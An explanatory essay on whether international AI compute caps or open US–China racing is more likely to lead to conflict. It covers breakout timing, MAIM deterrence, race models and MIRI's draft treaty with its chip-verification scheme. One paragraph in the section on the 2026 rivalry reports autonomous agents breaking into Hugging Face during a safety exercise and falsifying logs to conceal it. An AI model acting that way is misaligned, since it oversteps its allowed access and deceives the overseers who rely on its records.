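# International compute caps and the stability of great-power AI rivalry

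## What a compute cap is and what stability means

An international compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power ("compute") that states and companies may use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Compute includes chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Some proposals limit the size of a single training run, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Others limit the stock of chips, measured in H100-equivalents (the H100 is a common AI chip from the American firm Nvidia). The alternative is open racing, in which rivals develop AI with no agreed limit. The dispute is over whether a cap or open racing is more likely to lead to a dangerous confrontation between great powers, above all the United States and China.

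*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. It would forbid AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and require developers to show that they follow safety rules from 10^21 FLOP upwards. Governments would review the upper limit at least once a year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, later drafted its own treaty around the same 10^24 figure.

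No international compute cap is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these steps don't restrain anyone's development and include no verification or enforcement. Two months later Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared limits on AI development across the industry. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and that he named no starting figure. The evidence about caps therefore consists of proposals, mathematical models and analogies with older arms limits, which can't show directly how two governments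 would behave under a cap.

### Why limit compute

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy once it leaks, but compute requires physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for regulating compute, which is based on this difference. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Owners and governments can deny people access to chips. Inspectors can check the total compute used, which is calculated from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production, including the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

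The lower the cap, the smaller and less visible the clusters that inspectors have to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study, puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and cites an estimate of roughly 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible working rate, a cluster of that size passes 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. A hundred chips would take nine or ten months, using only as much electricity as a modest office building. Hardware progress also makes the search harder. At the study's rate of improvement, 1.6 times more computation per watt each year, a cluster as powerful as the 130-megawatt one would need only about 12 megawatts after five years.

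Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Most proposals target training because new abilities come from it, but the same chips can do both. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical company that spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable. Under a slowdown, that share falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%, but the company keeps its chips. A government that wanted to leave the limit and gain a decisive lead, a move known as breakout, could start by switching those chips back to making models more capable. It could also use chips that nobody knew about. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, regards unmonitored compute as the basic way around almost any limit on AI research.

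### How rivalry becomes unstable

Political scientists worked out most of the relevant ideas for ships and missiles. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. The paper gives the example of the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but Germany knew that the same fleet could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel. Britain, in turn, saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain.

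Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side builds more arms out of fear of what the other will build. Two states that defend themselves with coastal guns come close to it, because the guns cannot cross the sea, so neither state needs to add one when the other does. Battleships are less stable because they can attack the other state's coast, which gives that state a reason to build more of its own.

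Crisis stability holds when neither side in a confrontation gains by acting first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) illustrates the idea with a joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set out to remove the "incentives for a first nuclear strike" by favouring weapons that would survive one. A missile submarine hidden at sea is such a weapon, so its owner does not need to fire early for fear of losing it. Crisis stability can exist without arms-race stability, since rivals may keep adding submarines for decades while neither could gain by striking first.

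The commitment problem is that states cannot credibly promise how they will behave in the future. Fearon used it in *Rationalist explanations for war* to explain why states sometimes fight even though a bargain would leave both better off. For example, if Ukraine gave up territory for peace without a security guarantee, nothing would stop Russia from demanding more a few years later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives this example and argues that AI makes the problem especially severe. The first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might become strong enough to ignore all its earlier promises.

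Such a fear can lead a state to use force in two ways. In a preventive attack, it strikes now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In a preemptive attack, it strikes first because the rival seems about to strike.

### The timing condition

A government's willingness to accept a cap depends heavily on what it would lose if the other side cheated. Jervis observed that states that can survive being cheated have a "margin of time and error", so they can wait to see what the other side does and need not react to the first ambiguous sign. For a compute cap, this margin can be calculated.

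detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time runs from the start of a breakout to the point where it gives a decisive advantage. Detection time is how long the other side takes to notice, and warning time is the breakout time that remains after that. Decision time is how long the other side then takes to confirm the evidence and choose a course, and response time is how long its countermeasure takes to work. Decision and response together must fit within the warning time.

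In a hypothetical example, two states, A and B, are under a cap. A starts a secret training programme that would give it a decisive lead after 12 months. B notices after 4 months, spends 2 months checking and deciding, and needs 3 months to restart its own training at full scale. That adds up to 9 months, so B has 3 months to spare and can ask for an inspection and wait for the answer.

If better algorithms cut A's breakout time to 8 months and nothing else changes, B still needs 9, so its restarted programme arrives a month too late. B could skip the 2 months of checking and finish in 7, but it may then end the agreement over a false alarm. It could also attack A's data centres instead of restarting its own, which might take two weeks rather than 3 months, reducing B's total to 6.5 months. Force becomes attractive here only because it is quick. An open withdrawal by A would be far less dangerous,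 because detection would take no time and B would need only 5 months.

All of these quantities change over time. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if both sides keep installing chips during a pause, a secret advance would reach the frontier faster with each month that passes, leaving less time to respond even if nobody has cheated.

### The case for caps and the case against

Defenders of caps argue that racing impairs judgement. Brundage, in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that companies and countries that fear coming second cut corners on safety and security. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two rivals might go to war, each believing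 that it had a good chance of winning. A cap replaces guesswork with declared data centres and inspectors. It also keeps both sides well short of the capability that each would most fear in the other's hands. A side that cheated would still be far from that capability, and the other would have months to demand an explanation and, if the explanation was bad, resume its own training. Both sides also benefit from a smaller chance that anyone builds a system beyond human control, which no race can offer, and a side that wrecks the agreement exposes itself to that danger again. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) concludes that cooperation promises most of the benefits of racing at much smaller risk.

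Critics answer that a cap increases the reward for breaking it. A secret project that might gain only a few weeks on a rival running at full speed can open a decisive lead over one that has stopped, since that rival has to restart its laboratories before it can catch up. The economist Thomas Schelling similarly argued that a disarmed world is more dangerous in a crisis. A sharp limit also creates suspicion, because every unexplained power line or missing crate of chips looks like a breach, and an innocent government may be unable to clear itself. Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection with Kreps and Brundage, find military and civilian AI so entangled that real verification would expose a state's military and economic secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which lets more actors violate an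 agreement and makes enforcement harder. Kreps sees the greatest danger in the long period before advanced AI arrives, when governments misread each other's progress, and a cap would make that period longer. A government that expects the agreement to fail wants to leave first, even if its expectation is wrong.

Kreps was writing about the pace of development, not caps, and the remedies she proposes, including compute tracking and hardware audits, are things a cap's inspectors would do anyway. Her argument is strongest against a cap with poor inspection. The defenders, in turn, can assume a patient victim only where the timing condition holds. Much of the disagreement is therefore about magnitudes that nobody has measured.

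### Two meanings of "destabilize"

People who call a cap destabilizing may mean that the agreement will collapse back into racing, or that a crisis under it will end in the use of force, such as a cyberattack or a missile strike on a data centre. A cap that holds peacefully for five years and then lapses has still prevented five years of racing, although the race may restart with more chips and more hostility than before. But if a cap makes war even slightly more likely, it might not be worth having, however long it lasts. Either collapse or the use of force can happen without the other, and open racing can lead to an attack even without an agreement.

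Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if it saw a rival on the way to a decisive advantage. Evidence that arms agreements often break down does not settle how likely governments are to use force.

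### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a cap, to a race and to the older arms limits that people compare with them.

1. How much does a side gain by moving first? Jervis expected cooperation where the gains from exploiting others and the costs of being exploited are both low. Beliefs matter here as much as facts. Mueller, another contributor to the collection with Kreps and colleagues, warns that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is close to a disarming capability may still attack.

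2. How much warning does the other side have? Under a cap, the test is whether decision and response fit inside the warning time. In a race the response is faster, because both programmes are already running, but a rival's sudden advance crosses no agreed line that would raise the alarm.

3. How well can each side see the other? Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the checking of declared computing from the search for hidden data centres. They describe six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and spies. The human layers could start early, with uncertain results. The technical ones will probably remain open to evasion until research advances a good deal.

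4. What happens after a breach? Miotti's draft includes rehearsed plans for halting a training run and a hotline between leaders. It would also have governments report suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. Prepared steps shorten decision time. Without them, a government that catches a small violation may see little choice between ignoring it and ending the agreement. A race has no breach, so there the question becomes what a government does when it sees its rival pulling ahead.

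## Open racing between the United States and China

### The rivalry at the end of 2026

American companies lead the race, but only by months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate covers only released models, not those that laboratories in either country keep for internal use. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster.

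A gap of this size makes both sides wary of limits. A cap that froze everyone at their current level would keep China in second place, and one set slightly above today's best models would let China catch up while the American companies waited. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's main spokesman on the subject, said in May that he doubted there would be any AI talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

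The talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing that month. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an agreement with President Xi to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from China's Fudan University, credits the meeting with a more pragmatic approach to AI issues. In September the two leaders agreed on the incident channel and the regular dialogue. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

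The channel is for accidents like the one in July, when nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If Chinese agents did the same to an American hospital, Washington might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt message from Beijing could prevent that mistake. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

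Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI and to forbid autonomous AI in major military actions. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

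Neither government has offered to slow down. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Beijing's language is softer. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But a government can call for safety work while its companies train larger models every year. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Even so, Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the race rests partly on an American belief about Chinese intentions.

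Washington does favour a compute limit that applies only to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres there. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. A one-sided limit slows the weaker competitor without slowing the race, and it gives China a grievance that an agreed cap would have to settle. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, attributes the general reluctance to competition among companies and among countries, which prevents either from slowing down.

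### When a state would attack

In a race that neither side will slow, a government that expects to lose has a reason to use force. It gains from a preventive attack if the harm the attack averts is greater than the cost of the conflict:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability that the rival reaches a decisive lead if nobody interferes, and p₁ is that probability after an attack. L is the loss the government would suffer from that lead, and C is the expected cost of the conflict. If an attack would end the rival's programme for good, p₁ is zero and the rule simplifies to attacking if the expected loss from the rival's lead exceeds C.

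Suppose a government puts L, its loss if its rival gains a decisive lead, at 100 and the chance of that happening at 30%. A missile strike on the rival's data centres would reduce the chance only to 15%, because the rival would keep its researchers and rebuild. The strike would therefore avert an expected loss of 15. Conventional retaliation would cause a loss of 20, and a 5% chance of a nuclear war with a loss of 1,000 would add an expected 50. The total of 70 is far more than the 15 averted, so the government does not strike.

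Now suppose an intelligence report persuades the same government that the rival is 90% likely to succeed, while a strike would still cut the chance to 15%. The strike now averts an expected loss of 75 and looks worthwhile, even if nothing about the rival's programme has changed. A covert hack that cut the rival's chance from 30% to 25% would avert an expected loss of 5. If the hack's own expected harm were 2, it would be worthwhile even before the alarming report arrived. These numbers are invented, but they show why nuclear powers in a race are likely to be tempted by sabotage long before missile strikes.

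Both governments would be better off with a deal that avoided the attack, but Fearon's commitment problem makes one hard to reach, since a rising state can take back its concessions once it is stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed that the size and speed of the shift in power are decisive. If the shift is slow, the two states can adjust the terms year by year. But the declining state may lose more from a sudden, large shift than the rising state can concede beforehand, and then fighting is the better choice for it even with perfect information.

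*Known Unknowns* (2014), by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, adds that states choose whether to build up their power, and that a state has good reason not to start if it knows a visible build-up would provoke an attack. Preventive war is then likely only when the other side can't see clearly what the state is doing. A state may build in secret, hoping to avoid an attack, and its rival may attack a programme that does not exist. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an example of such a mistaken attack.

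Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the United States and China are close to the attack condition. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which keeps their estimate of p₀ low. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, so p₁ may be little better than p₀. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so C is enormous. The historical record mostly supports these doubts. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it, and the later strikes on Iran's nuclear sites hit a country without nuclear weapons. The doubts weaken if one side can see that its rival's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between the two countries.

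Fearon himself disputes L. In his chapter of the collection with Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with vastly superior AI could not safely invade a country that can still destroy some of its cities. The defender can disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, use decoys and, if missile defences become very good, smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory. Nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions before relying on it. Fearon concludes that a first-mover advantage of this kind is too unlikely to justify intensive racing or an attack. He admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues think that guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

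Fearon's argument is a strong account of what AI can do to a nuclear power over the next few years. It is less useful for judging the danger of an attack, which depends on what leaders believe at the time. A government that has spent years telling its public that whoever wins the AI race wins everything may find it hard to adopt Fearon's estimate of L during a crisis.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

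In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a theory of stability on the preventive motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stalemate in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

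The argument starts from the fear that a rival will build superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone would be in danger if it lost control. Other states therefore regard the project as a threat to their survival and will not wait for it to succeed.

They also have the means to stop it. Intelligence services can read a developer's internal messages and learn what to target. Insiders or hackers can then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, and the developer may mistake the damage for bad luck, since large training runs go wrong for many reasons. If covert methods fail, a state can openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre depends on. It can then escalate to missile strikes on data centres, and after that to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles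 are probably unnecessary.

A government can't easily protect its data centres from attack. No current defence can shield one above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it. A government that understands this will expect its bid for superintelligence to fail, so it won't make one. The result is a standoff in which AI continues to improve but no government makes an all-out bid for dominance.

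Hendrycks and colleagues claim that this standoff is already "the default regime" and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, but they list several measures to keep it stable. Rivals should spell out their escalation ladders, so that neither mistakes a hack for the start of a war. They should build large data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They might even share switches that turn projects off. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to gain time for such measures and do not expect it to last for decades.

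### What the critics say

The comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the weakest part of the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAD, a state that strikes first still suffers a devastating reply, so it gains nothing by hurrying, whereas a first strike under MAIM delays the rival's programme, and gains more if it comes before the rival has backed up its work or dispersed its chips. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether the parallel holds and whether sabotage would be as easy or as controllable as MAIM requires.

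Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney made a related argument in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Progress towards superintelligence has no signal as clear as a nuclear launch. Sabotage also tends only to delay development, since developers can store copies of a model elsewhere and bombing can't make people forget the algorithms they know. In the attack condition, p₁ gradually rises back towards p₀ after every attack, and the attacker has to decide whether to incur C again.

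Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on what states can observe. Chips and power consumption are visible, but they are poor measures of capability because a clever algorithm can make a modest cluster far more productive. A decisive advance could also come faster than an intelligence service can report it. Debs and Monteiro made the same point about conventional arms, which are easier to monitor. With poor information, a state may fail to detect and stop a real project, or may attack over one that doesn't exist.

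David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), accepts deterrence as a goal but asks what would have to change for it to work. Each side must know which act will trigger sabotage, and the trigger must come early enough for the other side to notice and respond. Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. Once a recursion is under way, there may be no time to stop it, so the trigger has to be some earlier activity that outsiders can see.

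Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a serious bid for superintelligence involves too many chips and people to stay hidden from a determined intelligence service. They add that deterrence can work even if a government is not certain its project will fail, as long as it knows the risk of sabotage is high enough to make the gamble unattractive. They think talks between governments can clarify vague red lines.

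The reply works best while frontier AI needs enormous data centres, and it weakens as the necessary compute shrinks. It also does little to prevent mistaken attacks, because a state acting on fear and incomplete evidence will sometimes misjudge the threat. Mueller's chapter in the collection with Kreps and colleagues raises a further problem with retaliation. It is obvious who launched a missile strike, but a victim may never learn who corrupted its training run or killed a key researcher. Sabotage is therefore safer for the saboteur and harder to deter.

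Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic to mutual deterrence, which they prefer to racing because it gives both sides a reason to slow down. But they don't expect it to do more than delay progress. They also warn that better security, which almost everyone recommends for other reasons, could make the standoff more dangerous. If laboratories became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles, which might start a war, would remain to enforce it.

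### An undeclared cap?

MAIM resembles a cap in that it limits what states may build and imposes consequences on those that exceed the limit. Hendrycks and colleagues would not welcome the comparison with a voluntary moratorium, which they dismiss as toothless because militaries want the capabilities it forbids and nobody can verify restraint. MAIM enforces its limit without requiring states to promise restraint.

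MAIM sets no numerical limit that a developer could look up and stay below, as it could under a treaty. Any rival may disable a project that it considers an unacceptable risk, so the effective limit depends on what the most nervous government with the means to act will tolerate, and it changes whenever that government changes its mind. No inspector can certify that a project is harmless, and nobody can appeal. Brundage, writing in the same collection as Mueller, would allow a coalition to threaten force against a state that breaks well-defined safety standards. He distinguishes this from a strike that happens partly because no standards exist, although he concedes that the line between the two can look thin.

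By that test, MAIM in its present form is closer to open racing under threat of sabotage than to a cap. It would become a cap if the two governments carried out the measures recommended to maintain it, including stated red lines and inspections. It would then have most of the elements of a treaty, with sabotage as the means of enforcement.

The claim that MAIM already operates is hard to test. Neither government has announced a red line of this kind in the 2026 talks, and both have kept building. Defenders of the claim can answer that nobody has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke sabotage. If so, the past few years of peaceful racing are not evidence that the deterrent works.

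### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

A race can also end badly without an attack, if a competitor wins by skipping precautions and then loses control of what it has built. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) and found, surprisingly, that information can increase the risk.

Each team in the model has a random capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The highest score wins the race, and the winner's system avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster.

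Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected value of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford more safety than this:

s = Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1)

Disaster is most likely when the race is close and enmity is high. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity lowers that chance to 60%, and increasing the lead to 0.6 while enmity stays full lowers it to 40%.

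Suppose two teams know nothing about either team's capability, including their own. If capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, each team does best with a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster rises to 67%, because the average lead is one third. Knowing both capabilities tells a team exactly how much safety it must give up, while a team without that information might already be well ahead and cut safety needlessly.

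In this example the average would be 67% even if each team learned only its own capability. Learning the rival's capability as well only changes which races are dangerous. Teams that discover they are level abandon almost all precautions, while a team that discovers it is far ahead can be more careful. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that whether openness is harmful depends on the conditions of the race.

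For the United States and China, a gap of months looks like a small Δ, and public test results make it visible to everyone. Under the model, this would put heavy pressure on safety. The model probably overstates that pressure, since customers and regulators punish real laboratories for unsafe products, and some safety work makes a system more useful instead of slowing its development. The model also leaves out war. Debs and Monteiro found that clear information about a rival makes a mistaken attack less likely, while Armstrong and colleagues found that it may encourage recklessness in a close race, and both can be true. Methods for testing models, which Bessent mentioned, may therefore be the most useful information to exchange, because they help both sides with safety and reveal little about who is ahead. Anything in the dialogue that lowers enmity also helps, without slowing either side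 down.

### The four questions for open racing

The gain from moving first is uncertain and depends on the kind of move, so leaders will act on their own guesses about it. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed rival seems unwise unless the attacker is nearly certain that the rival is about to win. Covert sabotage has small enough downsides to tempt a government that is much less afraid of losing. A dash for superintelligence might bring an enormous reward, or only a modest one if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons or if spies quickly copy the winner's work.

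Warning time is less of a problem than under a cap, at least for now, because neither side has to restart its programme. A recursion would change this. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold speedup of AI research, which would fit a decade of development into a year. If only the leader had this speedup, it would gain nine months on its rival every month. A follower that took four months to notice and react would fall three years further behind, so a seven-month gap would grow to more than three and a half years.

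Each side can see the other's released models and large data centres, but not the most important facts, such as how good the unreleased models are and how much of the research they already do. Espionage reveals some of this. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a government can't easily raise what it learns by spying with the other side, and neither government has to let anyone check its claims, so a mistaken belief can last a long time.

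A government that thinks its rival is pulling ahead has no agreed way to ask about it, because the incident channel covers only accidents, not successful training runs. Each government can therefore only act alone, by spending more, tightening export controls, or resorting to sabotage. Washington has relied on chip restrictions so far, and Beijing answers them with threats.

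## A draft treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP

In an open race, Washington and Beijing have no agreed way to check each other's AI programmes and no agreed response to anything alarming they find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty that would provide both, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They argue that developers are not on track to keep superintelligence under control, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify halting its development, for decades if necessary. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it yet.

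### What the draft would ban

The draft treaty's central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission, and officials could exempt safe uses such as medical AI.

The ban's threshold is below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the threshold. Many of them can be downloaded by anyone, so no treaty could recall them. The draft would instead forbid more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model already above the threshold. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that negotiators could change.

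Inspectors can't enforce a FLOP limit on chips they don't know about, so the draft also limits hardware. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters would have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Everyone could keep running existing AI models. Each government would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the limit. That looks optimistic, because the team's own timetable allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Governments would then update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

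At declared sites, inspectors would install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared computations to check whether the results match. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not verify. Officials would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and could cap yearly production to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

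The draft would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training one model across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on a specific use, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. They concede that a handful of people pursuing an unusual approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

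A council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would act by consensus, so each country would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, that body's director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

### How long a secret training run would take

A training run's length is its total operations divided by the combined speed of its chips. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 sustains about 10^15 operations per second, half its top speed in a low-precision number format. They call this realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, and the other times scale in proportion. If each chip sustained only 4 × 10^14 operations per second, every run would take two and a half times as long.

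| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,600 | 1.8 hours | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 16,000 | 10 minutes | 18 hours | 73 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

The 16-chip limit would work well when the treaty is signed, because a permitted cluster would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips would need only a week, and its chips would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices, which is little for a government. With 16,000 hidden chips, a state could reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's threshold, in about ten weeks. Nobody knows whether a model trained with that much compute would give the state a decisive advantage.

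If state A starts such a run and state B notices after four weeks, B has 45 days before the run ends. But Scher and colleagues rely on *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for a year after the treaty was signed, A could train an equally capable model in 24 days, finishing four days before B noticed. After two years, A would need only eight days.

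Better algorithms would also undermine the 16-chip allowance. Training that would take a permitted cluster two years when the treaty is signed would take eight months a year later, twelve weeks after two years and four weeks after three. This is why the treaty restricts research. If the restrictions halved the pace of progress, A's ten-week run would shrink to 24 days after two years rather than after one year, so they would slow the fall in training time but not stop it.

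A sudden advance would be worse because it would give no warning that the treaty was becoming unsafe. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size would reduce A's ten weeks to ten days.

Breakout takes longer than the final training run because A also has to assemble a team, test its methods, repeat failed runs and put the finished model to use. These steps could add months, and each gives B another chance to notice.

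A state could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. With a million H100-equivalents it would pass 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day, and sooner if it had kept adding chips during the halt. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips instead. A breakout might then take a decade or more, because a state would first have to build a chip industry. They decided the extra time was not clearly worth losing today's useful AI. Keeping the chips also helps stability in one way, because the victim of an open breakout would still have its own chips and could start training too.

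### Finding hidden chips

How much warning B gets depends on how soon it finds the hidden chips, and the 16-chip limit is far below the size that outsiders can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the methods in eight proposals and judged that the search for hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail. They think outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to conceal them, but that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 might stay hidden if a state did try. A site in that range would pass 10^24 FLOP in 3 to 28 hours.

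Cooling equipment can make a data centre recognisable in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the available sample, Joshua Clymer's data-centre classifier, which Koopmanschap and Barten use as a test, found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every site below that.

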